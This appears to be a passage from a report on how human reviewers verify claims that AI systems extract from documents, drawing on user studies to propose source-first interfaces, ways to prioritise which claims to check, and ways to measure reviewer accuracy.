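Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, provide some support for that argument. They timed 31 annotators checking whether citations fully supported each sentence in answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from direct quotations to free synthesis. Paraphrasing the quotations increased checking time by more than 40%. The sentences that were slowest to check took about three times as long as quotations, and came from a version in which GPT-4 answered without sources and software searched for citations afterwards.

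Wording alone does not explain the tripling in checking time. Cited sentences in the synthesized version averaged 3.14 citations, compared with 1.19 for quotations, so the annotators had more to read. The citations were also worse, fully supporting only 43.4% of the sentences. The study did not separately measure whether the annotators judged correctly, so it shows that synthesis takes longer to check but not that people miss more errors in it.

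The same annotators found the freer answers more useful. A system that returned only quotations would be easier to check, but readers would have to combine the quotations themselves. For a question asking whether two film directors come from the same country, the quoted answer was four sentences about the films and the directors, and the reader had to work out that the answer was no.

Labels could also mislead readers. Warren and colleagues asked eight chatbot users what a confidence score meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One user thought high confidence meant that the system had double-checked its answer. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the label "extracted" and think someone had compared the value with the document.

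A direct test would be simple to run. Two groups of reviewers would check the same records, some of them containing errors, but only one group would see the labels. A few inferences should be deliberately mislabeled "extracted", because a quick look at the passage may not be enough to catch an error in those. The researchers would then compare the groups' time and their accuracy on right and wrong values separately.

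### What to show first

The evidence favours showing the passage first, already open beside the claim. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source, so evidence behind a link will often go unread. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred excerpts tied to specific claims. For the tribunal's hearing date, the reviewer would see "17 January 2012" beside the line "Date of hearing: 17 January 2012", with the rest of section 2 around it and a link to the full decision.

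The model's explanation should come after the sources, ideally once the reviewer has made a first judgement. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, because an explanation may discourage people from looking at the sources. For an inferred claim, the reviewer needs some of the explanation from the start, since the passages alone don't show how the model combined them. The interface could show the premises, assumptions and operation as separate fields and leave out the persuasive prose.

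Highlights should make mismatches as visible as matches. In *Traceable Text*, a phrase with no counterpart in the note could remain unhighlighted, which hinted to readers that it might be invented. An interface could also mark such phrases in a warning colour. This works only if the matching is good. Of 159 links that experts reviewed in *Traceable Text*, 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning and 12 were wrong.

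No study has tested this whole arrangement. PaperTrail gave users more information about every claim, but they found it harder to use, which is a reason to avoid adding too much to the arrangement.

### Which claims to open when time is short

Checking everything takes a long time. The two doctors who verified summaries for *Traceable Text* typically needed 10 to 25 minutes for a 150-word summary and a 300-word note. People who were given passages in the CSIRO study took 33 seconds per answer, but even at that rate, 1,000 fields would take more than nine hours.

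A reviewer should start where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. For each claim, that is roughly

benefit per minute = chance that it is wrong × chance that the reviewer notices × harm if it stays / minutes to check

By this measure, the claims that a support checker has flagged come first. The earlier example had 74 flagged fields, 69 of them wrong, and reviewing them at 33 seconds each would take about 41 minutes. The software should use the flags to sort the fields but hide the checker's reasoning until the reviewer has decided. Otherwise the reviewer may simply agree with the checker.

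Inferred claims come next, although each takes longer to check. The accepted fields in the example had an error rate of about 1.2%. If an inferred claim takes three times as long to check as an extracted one, and the harm from an error and the chance of noticing it are similar, the inferred claim is worth checking first when its chance of being wrong is more than three times as high, or above 3.6%. Models have difficulty with linked facts and calculations, which suggests that many inferences will pass that threshold.

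This order can change when an error would cause serious harm. A drug dose or the name of an officer accused of using force is worth checking against the source even if the label is "extracted" and the checker has accepted it. A "not stated" entry is also worth checking when the missing fact would change a decision, such as an allergy in a medical record. For these entries, software should first search the document for likely wordings, so that the reviewer reads the whole text only when the search finds nothing.

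People need to review only a random sample of the remaining extracted claims. If the checker works as well as expected, 100 accepted fields should contain about one error. Five or six errors would suggest that the checker is missing many more on these documents than it did in testing.

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the records and counting how many the reviewers reject. The planted errors should include wrong names, wrong dates, and wrong inferences paired with correct quotations. The team should keep a list of them so that it can remove them afterwards. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 wrong dates but only 8 of 20 wrong inferences, they need more time or a better display for checking inferences.
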